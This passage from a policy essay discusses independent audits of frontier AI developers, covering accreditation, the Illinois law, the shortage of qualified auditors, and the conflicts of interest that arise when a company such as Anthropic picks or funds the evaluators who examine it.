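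The people who sell these services have an interest in what they recommend. That is a reason to be careful about their remedy, accreditation, more than about their diagnosis that standards are missing. Accreditation could easily keep out small technical groups such as METR, which have done most of the serious work on frontier models so far. Anthropic, which buys these services, agrees with the diagnosis. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that no standards yet exist for what evaluators inside a company should have access to or how they should report their findings.

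Defenders of the accord can argue that someone has to start. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the minimum standards for internal controls are due only a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. A serious audit takes months, so an auditor hired in December could still use those standards as criteria. But standards for a company's controls would not settle who is qualified to audit them, which is Desai's main point. If the audited companies also write the standards, they have a strong incentive to write ones they already meet.

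Some standards are coming from the market. Desai mentions a joint service by AICPA, the American accountants' institute, and AIUC, the AI Underwriting Company. It combines a SOC 2 examination, a common check on how a firm protects its customers' data, with technical tests of AI agents, which auditors repeat every quarter. The service would suit the office agent better than any of the laws above because it is aimed at agents, not at the companies that train frontier models. If the agent is updated monthly, though, a quarterly test would cover only one version in three.

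### The shortage of auditors

When the Illinois bill passed, the field had roughly a year and a half to build the expertise the law will require, according to MultiState. It currently has a few hundred specialists, by Brundage and colleagues' count, and developers compete to hire them.

Whether that is too few depends on the scope of the audits. Suppose ten developers need an audit each year, and a compliance audit on the Illinois model takes five person-years. The total is 50 person-years, which a field of a few hundred people could just about manage alongside its other work, especially since accountants could do part of it. If each developer has 20 systems and a proper architecture audit of each takes one person-year, the total is 200 person-years, or most of the field's capacity. These workloads are guesses, but the difference between them suggests that the shortage is a much better argument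 against broad architecture audits than against the Illinois law.

Desai points out that the work needs both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how attackers might exploit them, and assurance professionals, who know how to test a company's controls and weigh evidence. For the overnight service, an accountant might confirm that a manager had signed off on the classifier every quarter, and an AI researcher might measure how well it detects dangerous answers, but either could fail to check whether every answer goes through the classifier.

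Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, or at least $400 million a year combined. If a specialist costs $400,000 a year, including equipment and computing, $400 million would pay for 1,000 specialists, several times the present number, assuming that many can be trained. However, half of the money would come from Anthropic, a company those specialists would be examining.

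### Companies that choose their own auditor

In Illinois and under the accord, the developer picks its auditor. It can look for a firm with a reputation for leniency, and the Illinois ban on fees that depend on the audit's result does not prevent this.

In September 2026 more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed an open letter with stricter terms. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should keep full editorial control, and that a frontier company should not own them, govern them or have other significant business with them. Companies should also bring in several organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree. This last condition is probably the most useful against a company that looks for a lenient auditor, because such an auditor helps the company less when another is likely to contradict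 it.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic also announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments, and that SecureBio and Accenture were also working as evaluators.

METR fits the Forum's conditions fairly well, apart from its need for continued access. Accenture fits less clearly because in December 2025 it formed a business group with Anthropic to help corporate clients use Claude, which looks like the kind of other significant business the letter rules out. Accenture is large enough that income from Anthropic may be a small share of its total, so it might still pass Anthropic's test of financial dependence. But the people who evaluate Claude would work for a company that earns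 money when clients adopt it. Whether Accenture could conduct an Illinois audit would likewise depend on how a court read "financial interest".

Using government evaluators, as in the SAFE AI Act, would stop companies from choosing their own examiners. But the government would have to hire from the same few hundred people, at government salaries, and an agency may have its own reasons to be lenient or harsh with a particular company. A state could instead keep a list of qualified auditors and assign one to each developer, which would pay a fixed fee. This would be cheaper, and the developer could not reward an auditor for a favorable report. The Illinois bill already lets the state charge large developers for the cost of running the law, so adding the fee would extend that power only modestly.
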